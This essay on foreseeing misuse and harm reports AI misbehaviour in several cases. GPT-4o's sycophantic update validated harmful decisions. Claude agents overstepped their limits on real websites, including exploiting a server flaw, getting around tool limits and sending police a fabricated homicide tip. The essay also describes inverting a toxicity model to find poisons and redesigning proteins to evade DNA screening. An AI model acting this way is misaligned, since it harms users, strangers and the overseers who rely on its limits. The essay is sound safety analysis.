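The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules, and predictive models score each one for its likely effect on a disease and its likely toxicity. A useful effect raises the score and toxicity lowers it, and MegaSyn uses the scores to make better proposals. Urbina saw the toxicity model as a way to protect patients. He told Radiolab that a drug that cures cancer is no good if it stops the heart.

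People who build a safety device don't usually look for danger in it. The company's scientists had also spent decades using computers to improve health. They had vaguely heard of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but thought these did not apply to people who worked on computers. Even the company's projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not alerted them to the risk of misuse, seemingly because the work had a good purpose. Some of the computer scientists Do and colleagues interviewed reasoned the same way.

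The four authors wrote of misuse, "We are not trained to consider it," in a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They added that machine-learning research did not require it, which was not quite right. NeurIPS had made its authors write about broader impacts in 2020, but people who publish in chemistry journals would not have come across that rule. Urbina told Chemistry World that he had looked for guidance on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found none, and that he had never seen a machine-learning paper on toxicity with a section on misuse.

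Urbina says that within five minutes of starting to talk about misuse, he and Ekins saw what they could do. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the result surprised him less than the field's shock at it, because reversing such a model seemed a natural experiment. He advises a British programme for AI start-ups that asks every company, in its first weeks, how someone might misuse its technology and what the company would do about it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could probably have answered that question years before 2021.

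### A model that recognises harm can also seek it

Urbina changed the program so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score instead of lowering it, and left it running overnight. Within six hours it produced 40,000 candidates that scored within the range the team wanted. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some predicted to be even more toxic. The company synthesised none of them, and Urbina and Ekins decided not to narrow the list further. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina calls the experience surreal because it was so similar to the company's normal work.

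The same reversal is possible outside chemistry, because a model that can predict a bad outcome so that people can avoid it can also help someone seek it. Suppose an online casino ranks customers for special offers by how much they are likely to spend, minus a penalty for their predicted risk of addiction. If somebody turns the penalty into a bonus, the customers most likely to become addicted move towards the top of the list. The casino doesn't have to train a new model, because the old one already predicts that risk.

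No accuracy test would reveal this danger, because the model makes no error. A more accurate toxicity model protects patients better but also makes the reversed search more effective. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) makes a similar point about models trained on biological data, which can help researchers design treatments or help someone make a virus more dangerous.

The reversed search is probably less reliable than the ordinary one. A program that picks the highest predictions from a huge number of candidates also picks many that the model has overestimated. The most extreme candidates also tend to be the least like the training data. Nobody knows how many of the 40,000 predictions are right. Urbina accepted that the list would contain false positives, but thought there was a real possibility that some of the molecules were as toxic as predicted.

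### What asking first would have changed

The company could have started with a worst outcome, such as someone using MegaSyn to find a poison, and then asked who could run the program, who could change the scoring, and who would make the molecule.

The company already controlled access to MegaSyn because it was a commercial product, but it didn't promise restrictions on models for outside users until after the experiment. One option was an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a program on the company's server and receive the results. Users never get the program itself, so they can't rewrite its scoring. Ekins told Scientific American that an API could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity, and that the company could limit who used it and how many molecules they generated. He and his co-authors also suggested a waiting list, which would give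 a company time to check each applicant's credentials.

The company had recently published models that predict toxicity, and it could also have decided beforehand which parts to share. In the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of the workshop where Ekins showed his slides, many participants stress that release is immediately global and permanent. Urbina found it difficult to decide what to share because he strongly favours sharing data. But he noticed that new guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health encouraged sharing without a sentence on how people could misuse the data.

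The company could also have asked its customers what they wanted the molecules for. Companies that make DNA to order already screen their customers and the sequences they request, under voluntary guidance. The four authors believed that companies offering chemical synthesis did few such checks. A software company could not have changed that by itself.

These measures would have had limited effect, because anyone blocked from MegaSyn could have used similar software that is freely available. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a critical response to the commentary, argues that no API or ethics course would stop a determined state or a well-funded group. That is probably true, but access checks can still be useful against people with fewer resources.

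### Predicted toxicity and real weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, found the commentary "a little bit too alarmist". She told Radiolab that the company had something like a list of ingredients for a cake, and agreed that baking it would take an outstanding chef with a full kitchen. Scientists who had tried to make known agents more harmful had very often failed.

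Hunter (2024), in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, quotes Margaret Kosal, a security specialist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on the difficulty of synthesising the substance and handling it safely, which takes expertise and suitable materials. This is already difficult with known chemicals, and harder with new ones whose properties nobody has studied.

Von Csefalvay called the experiment "trivial genius", because anyone who designs drugs by computer knows that a search for low toxicity can become a search for high toxicity. He thought it very unlikely that an AI-designed chemical weapon would ever be more than a theoretical threat, because toxicity is only one of the properties such a weapon needs and existing chemical weapons are lethal enough. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes about scientific ethics, also said that existing weapons are lethal enough.

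If everyone in the field knew this, it is odd that Ekins and Urbina had not thought of it. Perhaps people knew it as a mathematical fact but had never connected it with someone who might want a poison. Avin also thought the reversal was obvious, but he concluded that the company should have tried it earlier, whereas von Csefalvay concluded that there was little to worry about.

The critics have the better argument about likelihood. The experiment did not show that anyone could make or use any molecule on the list, and nobody could responsibly test this. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied in Scientific American that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up work on a weapon. That is true if such work is slowed by the search for candidates, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kosal both think the hard part comes later.

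Evidence from medicine gives their view some support. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) report in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* that no small molecule designed with generative AI against a genuinely new "undruggable" cancer target has yet reached the clinic. But the comparison exaggerates the difficulty of designing a poison, which doesn't have to be safe for patients.

The original question was still worth asking, because a mass poisoning would be so severe that even a very unlikely route to one deserves a meeting and some control over access. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, however, told Scientific American that controls like the paper's proposed waiting list and restricted API could be premature until someone showed that the technology helps people develop weapons.

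### Whether to publish the finding

Ekins told Radiolab that he did not sleep after seeing the list. He and Urbina considered deleting it and telling no one. But other people could do the same thing, or might have done it already, and nobody would prepare for a danger they had never heard of. Urbina also saw a risk in telling people: "We could inspire instead of prevent." They decided to describe the result at the conference and in print, but withhold the specifics.

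The Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the commentary before the authors submitted it, according to Ekins's slides. The authors had already censored themselves, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut further details. Publication took five months, and the journal released the commentary by accident before telling the authors.

The press covered it around the world, and the FBI telephoned. In March 2022, staff from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council held a video call with the company and asked for the data. Ekins refused, as he had refused other scientists, because he did not want to be responsible if a chemist made something from the list. Urbina kept the list, encrypted, on a computer with no internet connection. Radiolab presents this as a precaution in case somebody else generates the same molecules and starts to make them.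 The choice is debatable, because deleting the list would have removed the risk of theft.

Publishing the demonstration may have spread the idea. If von Csefalvay is right that the whole field already knew it, chemists learned nothing from the commentary, but the headlines also reached non-chemists. Von Csefalvay himself worried that the publicity would lead to rules that slow medical research without making anybody safer.

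Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought the researchers were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. One could ask whether they needed to run the program at all, since they had worked out the idea in a five-minute conversation. But running it persuaded Ekins, who had expected a few molecules resembling a known weapon and got thousands. It probably also persuaded officials who would have ignored a thought experiment.

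The four authors recommended more ethics training for science students, particularly in computing, and discussion of misuse at scientific conferences. They wanted drug-discovery companies to agree on a code of conduct that included employee training, and they suggested a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules without a medical purpose. A later list of ten recommendations in Ekins's slides also includes human oversight and regulation of the software. Several of the ten, such as the waiting list and the API, control the use of an existing tool.

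By 2025, Ekins had doubts about the original decision. In his slides, he credits the publication with getting more people to engage with dual use, the potential for the same technology to serve good and harmful ends, but he also asks "should it have even happened?" He now advises researchers to weigh benefits and risks before they start, ask whether they should do the work at all, and plan how they will share the results. He also wonders whether restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

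### A study that began with the misuse question

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals considered misuse only after someone else raised it, but Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, started with that question. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how, in autumn 2023, he wondered whether people could use AI protein-design tools to disguise known toxins. DNA synthesis companies use software to detect dangerous orders, and a redesigned protein might get past it. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested this in computer simulations and found that the software was vulnerable.

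In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz says the study's second question was whether the researchers could work "quickly and quietly" with those affected to update the screening. They spent ten months doing so with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and published in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the improved software. The procedure comes from cybersecurity, where researchers who discover an unknown flaw usually keep it confidential until there is a fix.

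Researchers who want the sensitive data and code from the *Science* paper must apply to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. They state their identity, employer and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and the material falls into tiers by how hazardous it is. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to keep the arrangement going.

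The comparison is a little unfair to Ekins and Urbina. Horvitz's team had found a weakness in particular software, so they had someone to warn and something to repair. Ekins and Urbina had found a general property of predictive models, which no software update could remove. Horvitz's project, like theirs, began during preparations for a workshop.

Deciding what to publish was still not easy under the more careful process. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company that took part, told the National Academies workshop that reviewers of a report on the pilot project disagreed widely, each according to their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers could have the most influence, because the authors removed information until every reviewer was satisfied. An experiment could not settle the disagreement, since it would have meant making the proteins to see whether they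 were dangerous. Diggans wanted more formal norms for deciding which information is too hazardous to publish.

### What has changed by 2026

Some chemistry papers now include the kind of section on misuse that Urbina could not find in 2022. *BatGPT-Chem* (2025), a paper on a large language model for chemistry, reports that the model's developers removed known hazardous molecules from the training data and then tested the finished model with 500 high-risk requests. They saw no known toxic, addictive or explosive molecules in the answers. By the rule of three, 500 clean answers are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, and that limit applies only to similar requests. Checking answers against a list of known hazards also misses new hazardous molecules, which had alarmed Ekins most.

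*HybridMolGen* (2026) describes another molecule generator and acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds. Its developers filter out molecules with high predicted toxicity and plan to build safety constraints into the models they release. However, Urbina reversed this kind of component, and a toxicity filter only protects people while users can't alter it. The developers plan to offer both an API and trained models for download, and the filter would be much easier to protect in the API than in the downloaded models.

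*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) describes machine learning in chemistry as increasingly open to anyone with a computer and basic coding skills, and notes that language model agents can automate harder tasks. It also finds that most attention to dual use in the past two decades has gone to biology and powerful AI. An opinion article in TIME similarly complains that some AI companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical attacks.

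Some developers of biological models look for possible misuse before release. Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that his company, EvolutionaryScale, tests its protein models itself and then asks outside experts whether the benefits of releasing them outweigh the risks. For one model, the company left out virus-related training data. This made the model less useful to vaccine developers, and the company may include such data in future.

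Funders can ask about misuse even earlier. In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, launched a compact that encourages them to review a project's biological risks before they pay for it. Reviewers could have asked how MegaSyn might be misused before anyone had written its code. However, the compact originally dealt with traditional biosecurity and has only gradually come to cover computer models.

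Government oversight has been less steady. The United States issued a policy on dual-use biological research in May 2024, but an executive order rescinded it a year later and called for a replacement. Experts at a January 2026 workshop favoured several layers of defence, including controls on AI models, screening of synthesis orders, and preparation for attacks that get through (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They also warned that responsibility for these layers is split between government agencies, jurisdictions and private companies.

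## Tests that missed the harm in a ChatGPT update and in evaluations of Claude

The makers of MegaSyn never tested for misuse because they hadn't thought of it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in ChatGPT for some time before April 2025, and they tested every new version in several ways, but no test measured flattery. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model praised users and agreed with them too readily, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy, so OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

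OpenAI published two explanations of the ChatGPT update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and mostly an apology. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release in detail and adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. Both accounts need some caution because nobody outside OpenAI has the test results, but the second is easier to believe because it includes a decision that embarrasses the company.

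### What OpenAI tested before the release

OpenAI's engineers update GPT-4o by trying many small changes to its training separately, combining them in one model and then testing that model. They had released five major updates this way since May 2024.

The tests included offline evaluations, in which the model answered fixed sets of questions without real users. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model. The April update generally did well, even on the evaluations of behaviour.

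Experienced staff also talk to each new model to catch what automated tests miss, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some testers thought the April model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

A bad result on OpenAI's safety evaluations can stop a release. In April 2025, these evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime, and high-stakes questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also measured hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress. Someone the chatbot flatters into a bad decision isn't malicious and may never mention suicide, so most of these tests had little to do with the problem with the April update.

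Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which answers they preferred in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used ChatGPT. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

OpenAI then had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The decision was understandable at the time, because nobody could say how large the problem was, and a company that held back every update that some employee found slightly off would rarely release anything.

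A sycophancy test would have given OpenAI a score to discuss. The company already had researchers studying related subjects, including people's emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made their work part of the release process.

### How approval can rise while users are harmed

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a message, reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

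OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user writes that they have stopped taking their tablets and have never felt better. One possible answer congratulates them. The other asks which tablets they were and whether a doctor knows. The main signal scores the congratulation 0.3 and the question 0.8, while users' thumbs score them 0.9 and 0.5. If w is the weight on the thumbs, the total reward is

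(1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs

With w at 0.1, the congratulation earns 0.36 and the question 0.77, so training favours the question. With w at 0.6, the congratulation earns 0.66 and the question 0.62, so the model learns to congratulate people, even though the individual scores haven't changed and the main signal still rates the question higher. The favoured answer flips when w is about 0.56, and near that point a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour.

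The A/B test could not reveal the mistake because it measured success in much the same way, by users' approval. Testing the model on people who hadn't used it before didn't help, because new users like praise too.

Users can rate an answer within seconds, but it may harm them weeks later. Someone who stops taking their tablets and is praised for it by ChatGPT will probably click thumbs up. If they fall out with a worried sister and start confiding in ChatGPT every night instead, the usage figures improve too. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

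Averages hide the problem further. An A/B test might give the new model to 100,000 people, 100 of whom are in a state where flattery could do serious damage. Even if all 100 went from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. A one-point gain among everyone else would hide that drop.

One in a thousand is a reasonable guess. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same rate would mean about 750,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time of the April update.

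### A test for one vulnerable user

If OpenAI's team had started by asking what the worst outcome could be, they might have described a man at the beginning of a manic episode. He has stopped sleeping, believes he has a mission, and wants to spend his savings on it. He tells ChatGPT, which calls the plan brave. He reads the answer to his wife as proof, and a week later the money is gone. This could happen without anyone attacking the system or the chatbot stating anything false.

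The team could have turned this story into a test by writing a few hundred conversations in which an imaginary user slowly becomes more unwell, more angry, or more certain of something untrue. Clinicians would have decided beforehand which answers could make things worse. The team would then have run the old and new models on the same conversations and held the release if the new one did clearly worse.

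The conversations would have to be long, because a chatbot that questions a plan in its first answer may endorse it by its twentieth. Anthropic's multi-turn tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had up to 15 turns, which may be too few to simulate a delusion that grows over weeks.

They would also need cases in which the user is right or deserves comfort, because a cold chatbot that contradicted everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

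This test would have needed few conversations. Random testing for rare failures takes thousands, but a sycophantic model fails often when tested with the right kind of user. If the new model encouraged the imaginary user in one conversation in five, the chance of seeing no such failure in 30 independent conversations would be 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800.

At least one person outside OpenAI tried something like it. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. One example can't show how often this happened, or whether the previous version would have refused. But anyone at OpenAI who had thought of such a user could have typed the same message before the release and compared the two versions.

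This test would also have missed some vulnerable users, because testers can only write conversations for the kinds of people they think of. A tester who included a user with mania might still overlook a lonely fourteen-year-old. OpenAI's existing tests on suicide and health were also meant to catch harm to vulnerable users, and the update passed them.

### What OpenAI changed and what came afterwards

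OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it could tell from users' feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about a day.

Luckily, the ChatGPT update was bad enough for people to notice. A model only a little more flattering than the last one would have passed the same tests and might have stayed in use.

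In its second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a launch. It committed to stopping a launch for such faults based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models earlier and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

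The commitment to act on testers' impressions directly addresses what went wrong in April. Two remedies in OpenAI's first account are less convincing. OpenAI wrote that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but a person can be satisfied for a year with a chatbot that has replaced their friends. It also wanted to let users choose between several personalities, but the people whom flattery harms most may well choose a flattering one.

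The wider problem began before the update and continued after OpenAI withdrew it. Rolling Stone described people whose delusions ChatGPT had been reinforcing for some time. Kashmir Hill wrote about users whom the chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling," and her article then prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy at OpenAI, which compares the company's statements with its actions. Such stories can't show how many people became ill because of ChatGPT and how many were already ill and happened to be using it.

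In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before he killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the flattery that OpenAI withdrew cannot have contributed. His parents blame the design of GPT-4o more generally. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and it listed misuse and "unforeseeable use" among the causes of the harm. A court may have to decide what OpenAI could have foreseen, and it would do so already knowing what happened.

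### Hindsight and the flattery

It is difficult to judge people who missed a danger fairly, because hindsight bias makes them look more careless than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, in some cases falsely, and asked how likely each possible ending would have seemed beforehand. They tended to give a higher probability to the ending he had told them.

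One way to correct for hindsight is to look only at what people knew or wrote down before the outcome. OpenAI does badly by this standard. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, and the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The company also knew before the release that some testers were uneasy.

However, the testers' unease is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had found earlier updates slightly off, or how those updates turned out. If a tester dislikes the tone of every new model, the same remark in April predicted very little, and people remember it now only because this update failed. It would also help to see the full list of worries that staff discussed that spring, since sycophancy may have been one of many, most of which came to nothing.

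OpenAI also offers the excuse that people had used ChatGPT less for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. This may explain why sycophancy was a low priority, but not why OpenAI had no test for it, since the company was already studying emotional reliance.

OpenAI foresaw that a chatbot might flatter people and that this would be bad for some of them. Probably nobody could have predicted that this particular combination of changes would make this model do so. Much of the disagreement about foreseeability comes from confusing these two predictions, but a team needs only the first to write a test. Even testing fifty worries with thirty conversations each would have taken 1,500 conversations, a small number for a company that automates much of its testing.

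### Claude on real websites

In the second case, the problem arose during testing and didn't depend on a public release. Anthropic tests Claude partly as an agent, meaning that the model carries out a task by itself, opening web pages and filling in forms. Some of these tests use the real internet because customers will use Claude there.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions that Claude took on real websites and servers and that nobody had intended. Anthropic sorts the cases into four kinds: Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms that it should not have sent, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified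 each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases so far had "minimal real-world impact".

Anthropic describes four categories of incidents, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it doesn't say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed, or in what share of runs the incidents occurred. Readers can't tell whether Claude did this once in a hundred runs or once in a million. They also have only Anthropic's word that the impact was small, although the agencies it notified could presumably dispute that.

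Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Claude sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the website failed to load. Cross adds that a White House task force responded by demanding that AI companies disclose such behaviour immediately. The figure of 20 comes from a small news site and deserves some caution, but the Associated Press also reported that Claude had submitted forms to an unnamed government website.

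Anthropic describes most of the cases as forms of persistence, in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is not much use, so developers have reason to train models to persist. A test that scores only finished tasks gives the same mark to a model that stops at a restriction as to one that never got far enough to reach it.

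### The false tip in Philadelphia

The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On 18 July 2026 it was working on an automated assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases.

Claude filled in the form, writing that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The website contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but did not forbid sending forms.

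Claude's assignment was to do something plausible on a page, and sending a tip was the plausible thing to do there. This doesn't look much like persistence, since Claude had met no obstacle.

The website marked the message as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In a statement printed in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and told them to take all appropriate steps to keep false information away from the police.

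Anthropic accurately described the impact in this case as minimal, but the company can take little credit for that. In hazard analysis, a false witness statement in a police system is a hazard, and a spam filter on somebody else's website kept it from causing harm. If the filter had let the statement through, a detective might have spent a day looking for a witness who did not exist, or a family might have heard that somebody had finally come forward.

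Anthropic found most of the October cases in a review of transcripts that it began in July. It first checked cybersecurity tests, in which it asks Claude to attack a practice system and intends to block internet access. Claude had reached real systems in some earlier tests of this kind, and Anthropic reported those incidents on 30 July and 9 September. The reviewers then searched other tests for anything equally severe, found nothing, and moved on to milder cases.

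Searching by severity was a sensible way to use the reviewers' time, but it delayed the review of a false police tip. No one else was likely to report the tip, because its only trace outside Anthropic was among a website's spam. ChatGPT's flattery, by contrast, was discovered within three days because users could see it and complain.

### When the test can do harm

OpenAI's tests measured the wrong thing, and the model could harm people only after the company released it. Anthropic may have been measuring something sensible, such as whether Claude can use an unfamiliar website, but its test was itself a system acting on the world, and the police had never agreed to take part.

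Developers who ask about the worst outcome of a system before testing it therefore also need to ask about the worst outcome of the test itself. When Claude is tested on random web pages, one unacceptable outcome is that a stranger acts on something Claude made up. The team could see how this might happen just by listing what people use web forms for, such as ordering goods, booking appointments, reporting crimes and asking for help. In each case, someone may act on the message they receive.

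Nobody could have predicted that Claude would open that page in July, but automated testing covers so many pages that Claude was almost certain to open one like it. Suppose each run opens a random page, and one page in a thousand has a form that could hurt or seriously bother someone if it were submitted falsely. In 10,000 runs, Claude would open about ten such pages. The chance of opening none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. Developers who run many tests to find rare failures will also reach the rare pages where a failure matters.

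Anthropic's instructions listed forbidden actions, and Claude did something that was not on the list. A list of permitted actions would have been safer. Anthropic could have let Claude read any page but submit forms only on Anthropic-controlled copies of websites, and enforced this with a block outside the model. If Cross is right about the visa forms, the test also has to end when a copy fails to load, so that the agent can't look for the real site.

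According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits more clearly. The company adds that users give Claude ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and on classifiers, programs that detect and block suspicious actions.

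Anthropic had already installed one such classifier in August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says it looks for a model that tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The Philadelphia assignment would probably not have triggered it, because Claude was supposed to be on the web and did not try to break out.

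In October Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is also changing Claude's training. Rijo reports that the new monitoring tools blocked every case the company had described. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the developers knew about those cases when they built the tools.

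Copies of websites are tidier than real ones. If Anthropic makes the suspension permanent and tests Claude only on copies, its customers may be the first to see how the model behaves on the real web, with fewer people reading the transcripts.

### Hindsight and the false tip

The instructions' author did think about harm, since bans on purchases, accounts and destructive submissions are what a quick look for dangers would produce. A reader who already knows about the tip can find the gap in that list much more easily than the author could have. Someone writing "randomly selected webpages" in early July might have thought of shopping baskets and newsletter sign-ups, not a murder inquiry.

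Still, the author could have foreseen the risk without imagining a homicide. The ban on destructive submissions shows that somebody had considered what Claude might send, but had left Claude to judge what counted as destructive. A false report to the authorities is a familiar kind of harm, and a colleague who spent ten minutes asking what a form could do to its recipient would quite likely have thought of one.

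Anthropic had some warning about the model as well. In its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic notes that its earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, had described milder forms of such behaviour. The assessment also weakens the excuse that a model which has practised on imitation websites may mistake a real one for another exercise. When researchers edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. Anthropic had asked it to carry out an attack in that test, so the result may be weak evidence about Haiku and a web form. Still, it suggests that telling a model "this is real" is not enough protection.

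The Philadelphia tip came twelve days before Anthropic's first public report of tests that had reached real systems, though the company's review began the same month. If Cross's dates are right, Claude was still sending visa forms to the State Department in August. By then Anthropic had published that report and knew that a test could affect people outside it, so the excuse that the risk was clear only in hindsight is much weaker for the August forms than for the July tip.

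## A hazard analysis of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex

Four years before its flattering update to ChatGPT, OpenAI searched for harm much more systematically in Codex, a model that wrote computer code from descriptions in English. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. A version of it ran GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt, while the older GPT-3 solved none. Codex also made simple mistakes. In one test, its code had to add 3 to one of four numbers, subtract 4 from two others and multiply all four together. The code skipped one of the subtractions and multiplied only two of the numbers.

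The hazard analysis of Codex is an early and unusually complete attempt to apply safety engineering to a model that people could use for almost anything. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method, which borrows heavily from the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. Other systems overtook Codex long ago. The coding agents tested in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) can write whole web applications by themselves.

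### Testing ability before rating risk

Safety engineers usually know roughly what a system can do and how it fails before they list its hazards. Nobody knew this about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues tested its abilities first, an order they admit may seem counter-intuitive. They cared less about its overall score than about how complicated a task it could complete, because a model that can't keep track of five variables won't be able to design a weapon.

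Codex handled two or three variables that depended on each other, but did poorly with four or more. It failed at programs in which several processes run at once and must not interfere with each other. It could write a single function but couldn't plan a system with several parts. Changing one word in the request often changed whether the code was correct.

This qualifies the advice to ask about harm before testing. OpenAI could have named the losses it wanted to prevent without running Codex, but it needed some tests to judge how likely those losses were, because there was no experience with similar systems to draw on.

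### What could go wrong

The team looked for hazards in six areas: the model's applications, its alignment (whether it does what the user intends), product design, law, security and defence, and effects on the economy and environment. Chen and colleagues had already published many of the findings, along with the experiments behind them.

Insecure code was an obvious possible hazard, since Codex had learned from public code that contains plenty of it. The researchers had several sizes of the model write code that sets up encryption, and collected about 30,000 samples. They counted code as insecure only if it used settings that experts agree are bad, such as keys that are too short. A significant fraction of the samples used such settings, and larger models were not clearly better.

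Codex also wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy code. The researchers showed it three solved problems before each new one. Codex solved fewer of the new problems when the three solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little.

Over-reliance, which Khlaaf and colleagues call "falling asleep at the wheel", makes both problems worse. Codex's code often looked right when it wasn't, and a beginner would have particular trouble telling the difference. Later research supports the concern. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated code, describes a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their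 code was secure.

Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. It struggled to write some standard attacks on databases, though it had no trouble writing a program that encrypts every file in a folder, which is part of what ransomware does. They also talked to threat analysts and watched online forums, where they found no sign of people using language models to write malware.

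To test for bias, the researchers gave Codex the first line of a function and let it write the rest. It often allowed only two answers in a function named "gender", and some of its versions of a function named "race" offered only "white", "black" or "none". The economic findings were more tentative. Codex might displace some programmers, but programmers also spend time talking to colleagues and writing specifications, which it couldn't do for them. It also recommended some software packages more often than others, which could benefit the companies behind them.

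### Severity, likelihood and the matrix

A company can't tell from a list like this which hazards to deal with first, so Khlaaf and colleagues gave each hazard a number for severity and a letter for likelihood. Category 1, catastrophic, includes death and permanent total disability. Category 2, critical, includes injuries that put several people in hospital and serious errors affecting many people. Category 3, major, covers an injury or serious errors affecting a few people, and category 4, minor, covers harm with no long-term effect. The letters are A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) and E (improbable).

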